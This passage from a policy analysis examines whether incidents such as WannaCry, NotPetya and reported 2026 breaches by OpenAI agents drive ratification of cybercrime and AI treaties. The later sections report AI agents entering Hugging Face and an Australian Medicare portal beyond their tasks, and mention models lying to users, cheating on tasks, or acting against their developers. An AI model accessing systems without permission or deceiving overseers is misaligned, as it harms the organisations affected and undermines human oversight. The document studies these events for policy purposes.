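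The National Security Agency had already blamed North Korea by June, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Hill's *WH: Kim Jong Un behind massive WannaCry malware attack*. Bossert attributed the delay to caution, saying that a wrong accusation would have hurt national security more than a fast one would have helped it. American officials therefore seem to have spent most of those seven months confirming the answer and deciding whether to publish it.

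The second attack, NotPetya, began on 27 June 2017. Its main purpose was to disrupt Ukraine's banks, energy companies and government, although it looked like another ransom demand. It then spread to other countries. Britain blamed the Russian military on 15 February 2018, seven and a half months after the attack (Thuburn, 2018, *UK blames Russian military for 'NotPetya' cyber-attack*). The United States also blamed Russia (Meyer, 2018, *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*). Responsibility remained in dispute, as Russia's embassy in London replied that the British accusation was "not backed by any evidence" (TASS, 2018, *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia*).

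The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* separates the technical finding from the political judgement. The National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible". The government concluded from that assessment and "the broader context" that the Kremlin was responsible. The minister, Lord Ahmad, accused Russia of disregarding Ukraine's sovereignty but did not name any treaty it had broken.

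If the attacks pushed governments towards a treaty, the obvious one was the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention. States that join must make hacking and computer fraud crimes and help each other's police obtain electronic evidence. It had been in force since 2004, and countries outside Europe could join by invitation. The dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime* give these totals:

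| Date | Joined in the two years before | Joined in the two years after |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 12 May 2017 | 10 | 8 |
| NotPetya, 27 June 2017 | 9 | 8 |
| United States blames North Korea, 19 December 2017 | 9 | 8 |
| Britain and the United States blame Russia, 15 February 2018 | 8 | 8 |

States did not join any faster after the attacks or after governments named those responsible. Five joined between late March and the end of July 2018, but most of the countries that joined that year had probably started the process before WannaCry, since joining by invitation can take years. The Council of Europe invited Kazakhstan in April 2023, and its parliament passed the law on joining only in 2026, according to Zakon.kz, a Kazakh news site.

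An immediate and undisputed attribution would probably have made little difference to the number of ratifications. Of the states most involved, Britain, the United States and Ukraine were already parties, as was Denmark, whose shipping company Maersk was one of NotPetya's biggest victims. North Korea and Russia were not, but being blamed gave them no reason to join a treaty on helping foreign police. These attacks are therefore a poor test of how much delay matters, even though the seven months before attribution were nearly a third of the two years in which Birkland looks for the effects of an event.

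Governments responded to WannaCry in other ways. According to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2021), Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan joined Britain and the United States in blaming North Korea for the attack, with support from Denmark. American prosecutors later charged three North Korean military hackers, and Britain imposed sanctions on a company that had helped with the attack. A government can take these steps alone, without persuading a legislature to approve a treaty.

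The Budapest Convention has continued to grow slowly and now has 82 parties, according to the Council of Europe's *Milestones*.

### The UN cybercrime convention

Russia had long objected to the Budapest Convention and wanted a UN treaty instead. The UN General Assembly adopted one on 24 December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. The UN treaty enters into force ninety days after the fortieth ratification. The Budapest Convention needed only five ratifications, which took more than two years.

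As of 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed the UN Cybercrime Convention and three had ratified it, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The United States has not signed. The three countries that ratified it, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, did so between February and April 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

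More countries are preparing to ratify the convention. Kazakhstan's parliament approved it on 25 November, Zakon.kz reports, and Nicaragua's assembly approved it unanimously about a week later, according to ABC Color's *Asamblea Nacional de Nicaragua aprueba la Convención de la ONU* (2026). Neither country had yet deposited its ratification. Even Russia, which proposed the treaty, planned to send it to parliament only by the end of 2026 and to ratify it with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

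The convention enters into force once any forty states ratify it, so no single state can block it. It gained three ratifications in thirteen months, and at that rate it would need about fifteen years to reach forty. It is still too early to call it dormant, because the Terrorist Financing Convention had only four ratifications after twenty-one months and entered into force seven months later.

The ratifications so far also vary in what they cover. Qatar excluded three articles, on online child sexual abuse, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent. It said they conflicted with Islamic law and its own laws and values. In Nicaragua's debate, a governing-party deputy singled out the provisions on child abuse and intimate images as strengths of the treaty.

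Some governments already want to add to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes proposals from Russia and China for a protocol with many new offences. China's would make it an offence to deliberately spread false information with AI. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before they add any offences. States have also not agreed on rules for the convention's meetings, mainly because they disagree about the role of outside organisations. A protocol could make some governments hesitate to ratify the convention, since they might want to see the final protocol first.

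### What can stand in for a clear event

Scientific assessments have been the main substitute for an event in the treaties on diffuse harm. An international panel reviews the research, agrees on a summary and publishes it on a fixed date, which gives governments a shared account of the cause and something to respond to. The mercury assessment served this purpose before the negotiations. The climate panel's first report came out in 1990, two years before governments adopted the climate convention, and its second came out two years before the Kyoto Protocol.

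The effect of scientific assessments on ratification is harder to find. On 15 March 1988 an American-led panel announced that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and that CFCs were at least partly to blame. The US Senate had approved the Montreal Protocol the day before, and many of the later ratifications that year came just ahead of the deadline, so their timing is weak evidence that the announcement caused them. An assessment can reduce uncertainty about the cause of a harm, but it can't force a government to act by a certain date, and assessments had no visible effect on Russia's bargaining over the Kyoto Protocol.

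Scientists can also link a particular event to a diffuse cause. They use climate models to estimate the chance of, say, a heat wave in today's climate (p₁) and in a climate without human emissions (p₀). The probability ratio, p₁/p₀, is the factor by which emissions raised the chance. The share of the risk due to emissions is:

1 − p₀/p₁

If emissions raise the yearly chance of a heat wave from 1% to 4%, the ratio is 4 and the share of the risk due to emissions is 75%. This means that about three of every four heat waves that size would not have happened without the emissions, but nobody can say which three. It doesn't mean that emissions caused 75% of a particular heat wave. The hazard model of ratification has the same limit, because it can estimate how much incidents raise the rate of ratification but can't identify which ratifications they caused.

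In December 2004, two weeks after Russia deposited its Kyoto ratification, Peter Stott and two colleagues published the first major study of this kind, on the European summer of 2003. They found it very likely that human influence had at least doubled the risk of a summer that hot. Researchers now often publish results within days or weeks, soon enough to fall within a policy window. These studies tie a diffuse harm to a date and a place, which makes them the closest substitute for the single incident that such harm lacks. But they attribute the event to the world's emissions as a whole, not to any one state's. Calculating each state's share is a further step, and whether a state is responsible for its share is a legal question. In an advisory opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice said that science can determine how much each state has contributed to total emissions, but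 left responsibility for specific harm to be decided case by case.

Shared incident records work best when the losses are small but similar. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects around 1960, the World Health Organization set up a system for countries to pool reports of side effects, because a doctor who sees one or two cases can't tell whether they are part of a pattern or just chance.

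An invented example shows why pooling helps. Suppose each of twenty countries expects one unexplained failure of a hospital computer system a year, and each has three. A single country would see three or more by chance about 8% of the time, so its officials might reasonably ignore them. Across all twenty countries, there would be sixty failures where people expected twenty. The odds of that happening by chance are less than one in a billion. (Databases of AI incidents rely on the same reasoning.)

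The calculation assumes that countries count incidents in the same way and report all of them, but companies and governments have reasons to hide failures. Better reporting can also look like a rise in incidents. A record of incidents can replace a single dramatic event as evidence that a problem exists, as the count of hijackings did in 1969. But such a record rarely gets front-page coverage, and somebody still has to investigate the cause.

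Liability without proof of fault, as in the nuclear compensation convention, helps after the harm is done, though victims must still prove what caused their losses. A treaty can also settle in advance who is legally responsible. Under the 1972 convention on damage from space objects, the state that launched a satellite must pay for harm it causes on the ground, whoever built or operated the satellite. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada relied on the convention in its claim, and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to pay C$3 million.

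That rule works only if investigators know whose satellite fell. The international compensation fund for oil pollution, by contrast, can pay for damage from an unidentified ship if the victims show that the oil came from a tanker. A similar fund for cyberattacks might let a hospital claim for its losses without waiting seven months for governments to name the hackers.

None of this gives a government a new reason to ratify, because the rules protect victims only once the treaty is in force. Liability treaties, such as the hazardous cargo convention and the Kyiv Protocol, are also among the hardest to get ratified.

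## AI agreements not yet in force and the AI agent breaches of 2026

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, the first binding treaty on AI, opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its purpose is to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It needs only five ratifications to enter into force, compared with forty for the UN cybercrime convention, and by late October 2026 it had one, from the European Union. The Council of Europe, which also produced the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU.

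In the months after the EU ratified, the public learned that AI agents built by the American company OpenAI had broken into other organisations' computer systems. (An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs and using websites.) These breaches are an early test of whether an AI incident leads states to ratify an AI treaty.

### What the convention requires

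A framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves each state to work out the details in its own law. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) lists seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, equality, privacy, transparency and oversight, accountability, reliability, and safe innovation. States that join must make sure that AI activities comply with these principles from a system's design to its retirement.

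The European Commission's summary, in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025), describes more specific duties. If a welfare office used AI to screen benefit claims, the state would have to assess the risks to people's rights and take steps to reduce them. It would also have to tell claimants when they were dealing with a machine and give people whose rights the system had significantly affected an effective way to complain. The state must also have a domestic body that oversees compliance, and must consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI incompatible with human rights.

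The convention creates no new human rights and no court. Once it is in force, a Conference of the Parties will meet to discuss how states are applying it, make recommendations and consider amendments. Each state must report to the conference within two years of joining. Unlike the reporting deadline in resolution 1373, this deadline applies only to states that have joined, so it puts no pressure on other states to join.

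Early drafts of the treaty were stricter. They placed duties directly on the companies that supply or use AI, gave people specific rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision, and provided for bans on systems that posed an unacceptable risk. Negotiators dropped these provisions before finishing the text in March 2024. According to Hoxtell, most governments thought attracting many states mattered more than writing a demanding treaty.

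### Companies and national security

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs the benefits system. A state must also address the risks from all other companies' AI, but it can choose whether to apply the convention's own rules to those companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to the convention's explanatory report, these measures can be voluntary and need not involve a new law.

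States must declare which option they choose. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, records three declarations. Norway said it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures. The EU will apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, a detailed law passed in 2024.

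This choice was one of the most disputed points in the negotiations. Hoxtell, who interviewed seven participants and experts, reports that the European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and let states opt out. The United States, supported by Britain, Canada and Japan, insisted that the treaty cover companies only in states that opted in. President Biden could give orders to federal agencies, but Congress had not passed a law regulating AI companies, and American negotiators did not want to act before Congress did. Campaign groups objected that companies design and use most of the AI that threatens people's rights.

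The United States wanted the convention to cover national security uses of AI. Its officials argued that countries that disrespect human rights, such as China, could then join only by accepting limits on those uses. EU governments refused because they regard security as a matter for each country alone. The final text excludes activities that protect national security interests, but says states must still conduct them in line with international law. National defence is outside the treaty altogether because the Council of Europe's statute does not cover it.

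The convention also excludes research on AI systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The other governments accepted a weaker rule on companies, which helped to secure the American signature in September 2024. But Hoxtell considers it "highly unlikely" that the United States will ratify under President Trump, who rescinded the Biden order on AI that had shaped the American position. The concession will therefore probably not lead to American ratification for at least some years.

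### Which states can bring it into force

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch database listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, and at least three must come from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

All 27 EU countries are members, but EU law prevents them from ratifying separately. The Council of the European Union reasoned in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that the convention largely covers the same subjects as the AI Act, so the EU has the exclusive power to join and "only the Union should become a party". The convention itself would allow France or Germany to ratify, but doing so would break EU law.

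| Group | Number | Signed by 23 October 2026 | Ratified | Can supply the three Council of Europe ratifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| EU member states | 27 | 0 | 0 | Not under current EU law |
| Other Council of Europe members | 19 | 15 | 0 | Yes |
| Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | 5 | 5 | 0 | No |

The three must therefore come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. All of them have signed except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey. The last of the five can come from the same group or from a country outside Europe.

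No state can veto the treaty's entry into force, and a state's size makes no difference to whether its ratification counts. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino, which together have fewer than 600,000 people, could bring the treaty into force by ratifying it. Large states matter much more to what the treaty can achieve. If only those four joined, it would be in force without binding the United States or Britain, where some of the leading AI companies are based.

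The convention takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. Even if four states had ratified it on 24 October 2026, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027, so claims that it was in force in 2026 are wrong.

EU countries might be able to join later. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each of its members. If the other parties refuse, the Commission is supposed to propose that EU countries be allowed to join alongside the EU. But the parties will settle the voting rules in the year after the treaty enters into force, so this option cannot help the treaty reach five ratifications.

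Some EU governments were unhappy with the arrangement. When they approved the EU's signature in August 2024, 24 voted in favour and three abstained, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024). Portugal argued that the EU did not have exclusive power over the whole treaty, because the convention still touches on national security by requiring security activities to respect human rights. France said that if the EU got neither the 27 votes nor permission for its members to join, it would consider "all appropriate steps". The 2026 decision nevertheless kept the same position.

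The voting question could also affect whether other states join. If the treaty entered into force with five parties and the EU had 27 votes, it would hold 27 of the 31 votes. Even if all the other signatories joined, it would have 27 of 47. A small country might see little point in joining a conference where the EU alone held a majority. But the parties must adopt the voting rules by consensus, so a country that ratified early could object to giving the EU so many votes.

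The EU's decision made the treaty harder to bring into force because it kept EU member states from joining on their own. They already have to follow the AI Act, so ratifying would have required few changes to their laws, and three of them could have supplied the ratifications needed from Council of Europe members. Most of the remaining states first have to work out how the convention fits their own laws.

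### Reasons for the delay

The EU took twenty months after signing to ratify the convention, even though it already had a law that met the requirements. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025, nine months after the EU signed. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026, and the Council approved the decision on 21 April. The EU deposited its ratification on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026). A government that still has to write such a law could reasonably need longer.

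The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh thinks governments also have self-interested reasons to wait. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, describes his idea of "expressive hard law". The convention is hard law because, unlike an ethical code or a declaration, it binds the states that ratify it. For now, though, it mostly lets governments express support for human rights in AI. Signing improves their reputation, and the text is flexible enough that a signature does not force them to change their laws quickly.

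Jimoh's explanation resembles Haftel and Thompson's account of why Brazil signed investment treaties and left them unratified. But bringing the AI convention into force would be easier than ratifying Brazil's treaties was, because four willing governments would be enough. If signing gave every government all it wanted, none would have much reason to ratify.

Portfolio also reports a worry that once the treaty is in force, the Conference of the Parties will start interpreting it and may develop shared expectations about how states should regulate AI. Many governments now see AI as a matter of industrial policy and national security, and they may not want an international body to narrow their choices, especially if their competitors stay outside the treaty.

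Hoxtell concludes nearly the opposite about the conference, that if some important states ratify, others may follow because they want a say in its rules and early decisions. Both effects are plausible and could apply to different governments. A country with a large AI industry has more to lose from new expectations, while a small country without its own AI law may welcome guidance and a vote. The conference may therefore attract the states that the treaty needs to enter into force while deterring those that matter most to AI development.

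Since the negotiations began in 2022, Hoxtell writes, economic competition and national security have also overshadowed the early enthusiasm for binding international rules. In November 2025 he thought the convention would probably still get its five ratifications, but he doubted that enough states outside Europe would join to give it much influence.

It is too early to tell whether the treaty is dormant or just slow. By late October 2026, it had been open for signature for just over two years. The Budapest Convention, which had the same threshold for entry into force, took more than two years to reach it. The AI convention's record so far of many signatures and few ratifications fits both ordinary delay and Jimoh's theory. His theory will look much stronger if the signatories with no serious legal obstacles still have not ratified several years from now.

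### The breaches and their disclosure

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

Australia's government disclosed another breach in September. An OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
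|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI finds out | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI notifies the Australian government | 84 |

Attribution was easier than after the cyberattacks of 2017, because OpenAI, which ran the agent, identified it, and Australia did not have to gather evidence against a foreign government. But attribution depended on OpenAI noticing the breach and reporting it. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find out what had happened, and the Australian government did not learn of it for another thirty days.

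The delay also affects how to date the incident. A policy window can open only after the public and politicians hear about a harm, and in the Medicare case they heard in September, not June. The Hugging Face breach became public two months earlier, but the victim was a company, not a government.

Proof that OpenAI's agent was responsible is not enough to make the United States legally responsible for what a private company did. Australia would also need to rely on another rule, such as a duty on governments to supervise AI companies.

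Neither breach was a disaster on the scale of Soma or Fukushima. They matter more for showing that an AI agent could enter a government system weeks before its developer found out. Breaches like these can still be focusing events in Birkland's sense, but they probably put less pressure on a parliament than hundreds of deaths do.

### Whether the convention covers such conduct

The AI convention was not in force in June 2026, so it bound no one. The United States had signed but not ratified it. Australia had not signed, but it could do so at any time without an invitation because it had taken part in the negotiations. Australia's ratification would count towards the five needed for the convention to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members.

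If the convention had been in force and both countries had joined, the United States would have had to address the risks from OpenAI's agents. But because OpenAI was not acting on behalf of the government, the United States could have chosen voluntary measures. An American administration could then have pointed to the company's own safety policies and argued that the United States had met its obligation.

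The research exclusion could create another gap. It does not apply to an agent that a company has already released, but the convention covers an agent still being tested only if the testing could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That condition is awkward to apply when a test goes wrong, because the developers may not have expected the agent to reach anyone else's systems.

Even for a released agent, the harm has to concern the values the convention protects. Access to identifiable patients' records would clearly affect privacy, but access to national totals, such as the number of operations performed in a year, would be much harder to describe as a human rights problem. The same is true of a break-in at a company that hosts software. The principle of reliability comes closest to covering an agent that enters systems it should not, but the convention states it in general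 terms and sets no security standard.

The convention's explanatory report might help resolve some of these questions, but it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024). The parties would have to work out common answers in their conference, which does not exist yet.

The convention's clearest gap is that it does not require a government to warn another country that an AI agent has entered that country's systems, although it encourages states to share information about AI that could affect human rights. The notification convention that followed Chernobyl requires such warnings for nuclear accidents. A similar rule for AI would have addressed the thirty days between OpenAI's discovery and its notice to Australia, if it also required companies to tell their governments promptly. An early study for the AI convention identified cross-border harm as one of the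 gaps in existing law, but most of the final text deals with other problems.

The Budapest Convention is a closer match in some ways, because it deals with unauthorised access to computers and both the United States and Australia belong to it. But it only requires states to punish intentional access. A person who told an agent to break into a portal would be an ordinary suspect, but if the agent broke in during another task and nobody intended it, prosecutors would struggle to say who had committed the crime. The treaty's rules on sharing electronic evidence could still help investigators.

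The AI convention is therefore a poor fit for the breaches, much as the Geneva Protocol was for the sheep deaths at Dugway. A minister could cite the breaches as a reason to take AI rules seriously, but could not honestly claim that ratifying this treaty would have prevented them. Parties that chose to apply the convention's rules fully to companies would get more protection than those relying on voluntary measures. In the EU, the AI Act binds companies whether or not the convention enters into force.

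### How governments responded

The UN Security Council held a session on AI in September 2026. A debate creates no legal duties. The Council could create them by adopting a binding resolution on AI, like resolution 1373 on terrorist financing, but only if neither the United States nor China vetoed it.

The two countries had already taken very different positions on international AI rules. In September 2025, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In July, China had called for more global cooperation on AI governance, with an important role for the UN, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai.

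Governments can found an international organisation through a treaty or a political declaration. When China made its proposal, it left the arrangements to be discussed with countries that wanted to join. A founding treaty that requires ratification could become dormant like any other. A declaration needs no ratification, so work can begin sooner, but the commitments in it are not legally binding. Even a treaty might require little more of members than contributions and attendance. A rule on AI agents would have to be in the treaty itself or in a later agreement.

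Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human involvement, ended on 21 November with governments postponing a decision on binding rules. They have discussed these weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, so their disagreement long predates the 2026 breaches. The talks also concern military systems, while the breaches involved a company's agents. States still have no agreed text, so an incident cannot yet lead them to ratify a treaty on these weapons.

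A UN committee also split 79 to 57 in a vote on AI governance. The General Assembly's 1970 request for states to join the Tokyo Convention was unopposed but had no visible effect on ratifications, and a narrow majority is likely to have less influence. The split would make a worldwide AI treaty harder to negotiate, but it does not stop the Council of Europe convention from entering into force, because that convention needs only four more ratifications.

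The European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI on 12 November by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, members called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and wanted the EU to take a leading role. Most of the resolution concerned other subjects, including elections and the use of AI in EU institutions. The Parliament did not present it as a response to the breaches, and cannot open treaty negotiations by itself.

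The parliamentary vote shows some demand for a stronger treaty, but that demand could make governments less likely to ratify the existing one. A government that thinks the Council of Europe convention is too weak may prefer to work on a new one. Hijackings similarly led governments to move on from the Tokyo Convention to stricter rules within a year of its entry into force, but by then it already had the ratifications it needed.

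Developers can restrict what their agents can access, and national governments can require developers to report breaches, without waiting for a treaty. These measures may reduce the danger sooner than a framework convention would. They may also make ratification seem less urgent, as national laws on lifeboats and radio watches may have done for the *Titanic* convention.

### Ratifications since the breaches

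No state or organisation ratified the AI convention between the breaches and 23 October 2026. The EU ratified it on 15 May, more than a month before the agent entered the Medicare portal, so the breach cannot have caused that ratification. Albania, the most recent signatory, also signed before the breach, on 15 June.

Signatures had come slowly but fairly regularly. Ten parties signed on the opening day, and eleven more signed over the next 21 months. None signed in the 130 days from Albania's signature to 23 October. This was the longest gap so far, but only 20 days longer than one in the summer of 2025, so it does not show that the breaches discouraged anyone from signing.

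The absence of new ratifications is also weak evidence. The convention gained one ratification in its first 22 months. At that rate, the expected number in any three months is about 0.14. If the breaches had quadrupled the rate, the expected number would rise to 0.55, and there would still be a 58% chance of seeing none. The late October figures can rule out a sudden rush to ratify, but not a large proportional increase.

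No state had ratified the UN cybercrime convention after the breaches either. Kazakhstan's and Nicaragua's parliaments have since approved it, but there is little sign that the breaches by OpenAI's agents influenced them.

The earlier cases also suggest that a few months is too short to judge whether an incident will lead to ratification. The six incident-driven ratifications took a median of about fifteen months, and the first committing step took about six. By early December 2026, the Hugging Face breach had been public for about five months and the Medicare breach for less than three. A bill sent to a parliament, or a government's announcement that it will ratify, would therefore be a better early sign than the deposit of a ratification.

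Even a ratification in 2027 could result from plans made before the breaches. Switzerland's government announced in February 2025 that it would ratify the AI convention, and planned to have a draft law ready for consultation by the end of 2026. If Switzerland ratifies on roughly that timetable, the breaches will have had little to do with it, even if Swiss ministers mention them in parliament. Australia would be a more informative case because it suffered one of the breaches and had not signed the convention two years after it opened for signature. A decision to join soon afterwards would be much harder to attribute to earlier plans.

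## Whether an AI incident could bring an AI treaty into force

The breaches of 2026 had brought no new ratifications of the AI convention by late October, but a worse incident might. The international lawyer Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, he points out, and the United Nations followed the Second. He chose crises that led to something, so his examples don't show how often a crisis has that effect. Anyone who hopes for the same with AI has to believe five things:

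1. A serious incident will occur.
2. Governments will recognise it and trace it to AI.
3. A finished treaty will govern the conduct that caused it.
4. The states that matter to that treaty will feel the harm.
5. Those states will act before attention fades.

### An incident that people can trace to AI

The first premise has the most support, because OpenAI's agents have already broken into other organisations' systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists events that could serve as a "warning shot" by revealing a danger while there is still time to respond. They include a small disaster, an AI system that slowly accumulates resources, and one that tries to act against its developers' wishes and fails.

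The people most worried about AI are the least able to rely on a survivable incident to prompt ratification. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect the hardest safety problems to appear only when AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If so, the first incident serious enough to frighten governments might be one that people could not recover from. But they point out that current models already lie to users and cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts, which suggests that smaller failures will come first. Some warning is therefore likely, though it may be too small to make governments act.

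The best support for the second premise is that a developer can often recognise its own agent from its records, as OpenAI did. Those records may not exist if an attacker runs a freely available model on private computers. People also disagree about what counts as an AI incident. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that definitions vary widely, and that one large database includes harms that are only alleged. Chesterman wants a global rule requiring that an AI system's actions always be traceable to a person, company or state, but no such rule exists.

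Governments can act without proof that would hold up in court, as Britain did when it blamed Russia for NotPetya. But accusing a rival is much easier than restricting a profitable industry at home, so governments may demand stronger evidence before they ratify an AI treaty.

### Treaties that exist only as drafts

The third premise does not yet hold for the most capable AI systems. The Council of Europe's convention is a finished text, but it fits the 2026 breaches poorly and doesn't limit how powerful companies may make their models. Researchers have drafted treaties that would set such limits, but no governments have agreed on them, so they are not dormant treaties.

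Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wrote one of the most detailed drafts. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until developers can build it safely. It would ban training a model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform, and would require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Some models available in 2025 were trained with four or five times the upper limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored building.

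Under the agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would have to "assist, or not impede" reasonable efforts to enforce the ban against non-members, but would not have to enforce it themselves. The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each had a veto. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, had a fifteen-member council that decided by majority vote. The newer design is probably easier for the two leading AI powers to accept, but harder for other states.

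None of the fifteen articles in the newer draft covers entry into force. If governments adopted the text as it stands, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties every negotiating state would have to consent before the treaty bound anyone. If the United States, China and thirty other countries negotiated it, any one of them could keep it from taking effect.

Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a treaty that would be open to all states and enter into force 60 days after the second ratification. Two countries with no AI industry could therefore bring it into force, but it would then bind nobody who trains large models.

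Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals of this kind and found suggested computing limits from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. They recommend a "conditional" treaty under which government AI safety institutes would test each model above some limit during its development, and states would pause development if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. They say the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective, but their list of provisions doesn't include a threshold for entry into force. They also want companies to report the harm their AI causes, because people may respond only to concrete harm and the reports could build support for a treaty.

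Because there is no agreed text, a treaty limiting AI training would probably take longer to negotiate after an incident than the notification convention, which governments wrote within five months of Chernobyl. That convention required states to send warnings, while a limit on training would require the two strongest AI powers to give up something they both want. An existing draft could save time, but the two powers would probably renegotiate every number in it.

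### Rivalry and domestic control

The fourth premise mainly concerns the United States and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. In one of them, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe 1944 to 1951 as a brief period when governments seriously considered placing all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The American proposal to do this, the Baruch Plan, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the American lead. According to another work in the review, the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries.

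An AI incident that hurt both the United States and China might create a similar shared interest. If a Chinese model caused an incident that hurt only the United States, the result would more likely be sanctions.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the argument about rivalry into a mathematical model. Two states race to deploy AI that can do all the mental work people can. It is worth V to whoever controls it, costs I to deploy, and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a loss D, whichever of them deployed it. The state that comes second gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are:

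First state: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second state: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state races when being first pays more than being second. The loss D is the same in both lines and cancels out, so a state races whenever:

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose that I is 10, π is 50% and the second state gets nothing. Each state then races once V exceeds 20, whether it would lose 100 or 1,000 in a catastrophe. An incident that only convinces governments that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought therefore does not slow the race. If it also convinces them that AI is less safe, the race slows somewhat. For example, if π fell to 25%, each state would race only once V exceeded 40.

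The states in this basic game cannot make a binding agreement, but they could both do better with one. If V is 60 and D is 100, the first state can expect to lose 30 and the second 50, whereas both would get zero if neither deployed. Each races only because it expects the other to. An incident that raised their estimate of D would make a treaty more valuable to both, but each would still need assurance that the other was complying. Real governments may also disagree about π, or believe that their own AI would be safe and their rival's would not.

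Governments could also respond to an incident with domestic rules. Chesterman reports that worries about cybersecurity led the Trump administration to arrange voluntary government checks of the most advanced models before release. Governments can take such steps without a rival's agreement, but national rules have limited value against a shared danger. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That prospect could persuade American officials to seek a treaty, or to avoid restricting their own companies at all.

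Chesterman argues that a few private firms make many of the important decisions about advanced AI, including how quickly to build it and when to release it. Even after an incident harmed its country, a government could hesitate to ratify a treaty because so much of its economy depends on these firms.

### Acting before attention fades

Earlier cases give the fifth premise some support, since the six incident-driven ratifications took a median of about fifteen months. A treaty limiting AI would probably take longer because each side would want to verify the other's compliance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that the vast majority of the verification methods they examined need years of research before they can be used. Inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, but only with the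 host government's permission. One device that could monitor what existing chips are doing might take up to two years to design and test, which is about as long as the policy window.

After an incident, governments could take a smaller first step. Scher and colleagues outline a five-stage plan that begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, followed by secure lines between officials and confidential yearly reports on important AI systems. Binding limits come only in the third stage. A declaration needs no ratification, so the two leaders could make one within weeks, but it could achieve as little as the repeated appeals to ratify the test ban.

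All five premises have to hold, so moderate doubts about each one add up. For illustration, if each had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 17%. At 90% each, it would be 59%. Several incidents would create several chances for a treaty to come into force, but the lack of a treaty and the rivalry between the two powers would probably persist from one incident to the next.

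### Three imagined incidents

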